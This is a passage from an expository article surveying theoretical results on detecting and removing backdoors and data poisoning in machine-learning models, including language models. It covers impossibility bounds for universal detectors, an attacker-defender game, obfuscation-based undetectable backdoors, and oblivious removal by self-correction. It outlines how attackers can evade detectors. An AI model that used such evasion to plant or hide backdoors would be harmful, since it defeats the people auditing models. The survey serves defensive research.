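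A universal detector must keep its error at or below α for every possible P₀ and P_b, provided that the two distributions overlap by no more than a small amount β. The impossibility theorem grants the detector much more than a real defender would have. It sees the whole training set and knows P₀ exactly, but it doesn't know P_b. If there are infinitely many possible examples, no such detector can guarantee an error below ½. If the number of possible examples is a finite number |X|, the guarantee requires

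N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √( ¼ (ln 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) · ln(1/(2α)) )

A defender who has only the finished model can't do better, because training adds no information about whether the data was poisoned. Extra clean examples don't help either, since the detector in the theorem is already given the clean distribution.

A small example shows why a detector that knows nothing about the attack must fail. Suppose there are a million possible images, all equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly chooses 1,000 of them and draws all the poisoned data from those. A defender examines a dataset of ten images. Each image could easily appear in clean data, so the only possible clue is a repeated image, which is more likely when the images come from the attacker's smaller collection. But ten poisoned images include a repeat only about 4% of the time. A defender who knew the attacker's 1,000 images could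 easily detect the poisoning, because the probability that ten clean images would all come from that collection is only 10⁻³⁰.

There are far more than a million possible real images. Pichler and colleagues calculate the minimum number of training examples a universal detector would need for an error of 10% and an overlap of 0.1%. For CIFAR-10, it would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ images, but the dataset has 50,000. For the Adult dataset, a table of personal data with far fewer possible entries, the minimum is still in the billions. For Iris, a tiny table of flower measurements, the formula gives about 60, fewer than the 150 flowers in the dataset. They also prove that detection is always possible when the number of possible examples is small enough for the amount of data, and they derive a similar limit for detectors that check individual inputs.

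The theorem concerns the worst case. For every detector, some combination of clean data and attack defeats it, but that combination may look nothing like real photographs with a yellow square on them. The definition also doesn't require the poison to install a working backdoor, so some of the attacks it counts might be harmless.

Pichler and colleagues give one example in which the attack works. Their detector reduces each data point to a single number and checks whether these numbers have the expected distribution. An attacker who knows how the detector calculates the numbers can move points and change their labels without altering that distribution. In a simulation with 150 points, half of them poisoned, the attack clearly changed the classifier's decisions, but the data still passed the detector's test.

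Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detectors can still work in particular circumstances, but each detector must assume something about the data or the attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from examples of natural features that work as triggers.

### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, identify an assumption that makes detection possible. Their defender doesn't have to judge a model on its own. Instead, the defender receives the model together with one input and must decide whether that input is a trigger. The game has four steps:

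1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions that answer 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x* but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each half of the time, and has to say which.

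The defender has the full description of the function and can draw more random inputs. The attacker knows the defender's method and can change the function in any way that meets these conditions, with or without poisoned data.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues note that if attackers could choose their own triggers, they could easily plant undetectable backdoors. The attacker must also choose f before learning the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could give f an exception at that point and then remove that exception to make f*, and the defender couldn't tell which function was the original.

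If computing time is unlimited, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is roughly 1 minus a constant times d · ε, where d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. The defender therefore almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender wins by learning new functions from the suspect function's outputs. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, learns a function from these labels and uses it to predict the output on the input being tested. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's output, the input is probably a trigger.

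Suppose the attacker changed one answer in 10,000 and d is 10. Each round then uses about 2,000 inputs, and at least four rounds in five contain none of the changed answers, so the fresh functions mostly learn the original behaviour. With enough rounds, the defender provably flags at most about 1% of ordinary inputs by mistake and misses at most about 2% of triggers.

This guarantee is of little use for large neural networks, because their VC dimension generally grows with the number of parameters. For a network with billions of parameters, the guarantee would cover only attackers who change a tiny share of its answers. The method may also take far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently, but nobody has proved that neural networks in general can be learned efficiently.

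Some classes have a faster defence. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to an input, and a tree that makes an exception for very few inputs needs a long series of tests to single them out. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to count the tests applied to the suspect input and raise an alarm if there are unusually many. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in 1,000 undergoes 20 or more tests.

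At the other extreme, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for all Boolean circuits of moderate size. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to scramble circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that compute the same function. The attacker starts with a scrambled circuit whose outputs look random, flips its output on the trigger and scrambles it again. The defender can't detect the change because the original output is unpredictable and the scrambling hides the edit to the circuit.

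Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient method can protect every possible network. But the original function in this proof is itself a scrambled circuit whose outputs look random, unlike a useful image classifier. Bogdanov and colleagues make the same criticism of other work that uses obfuscation to plant undetectable backdoors in language models. In that work, even the models without backdoors contain scrambled circuits, and the constructions are far too inefficient for practical use.

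### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare such removal to handwashing, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Two of them, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, also worked on the 2022 proofs of undetectability.

The method is based on an idea from the 1980s for correcting programs that give wrong answers on some inputs. Suppose the right answer is always three times the input, but a backdoored model returns 100 for an input of 5. The defender picks a random number such as 2, runs the model on 5 + 2 = 7 and on 2, and subtracts the answers to get 21 − 6 = 15. This avoids the backdoor because the defender never runs the model on 5. The defender repeats this with other random numbers, so an occasional wrong answer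 does little damage.

The full method chooses its questions so that each one, taken separately, looks like an ordinary input, because a generally accurate model can be trusted on such inputs. It works without access to the weights and assumes nothing about how the attacker built the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had analysed a different defence, which adds random noise to an input several times and averages the answers. An attacker can defeat that defence by corrupting the model's answers for all inputs near the target.

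The subtraction works because the correct answers follow a simple rule. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that removal is possible when the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function. They also cover a class that includes functions of only a few variables and shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that photograph labels or the correct answers to chatbot prompts follow such a rule. The researchers call their evidence for real-world use preliminary.

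They also prove that no secure removal method can work for every distribution of data, so removal requires an assumption too. They assume that the labels roughly follow a linear rule, which is an assumption about the task rather than the attacker. A defender with trustworthy labelled data can check this, but can't check whether a trigger is small before finding it.
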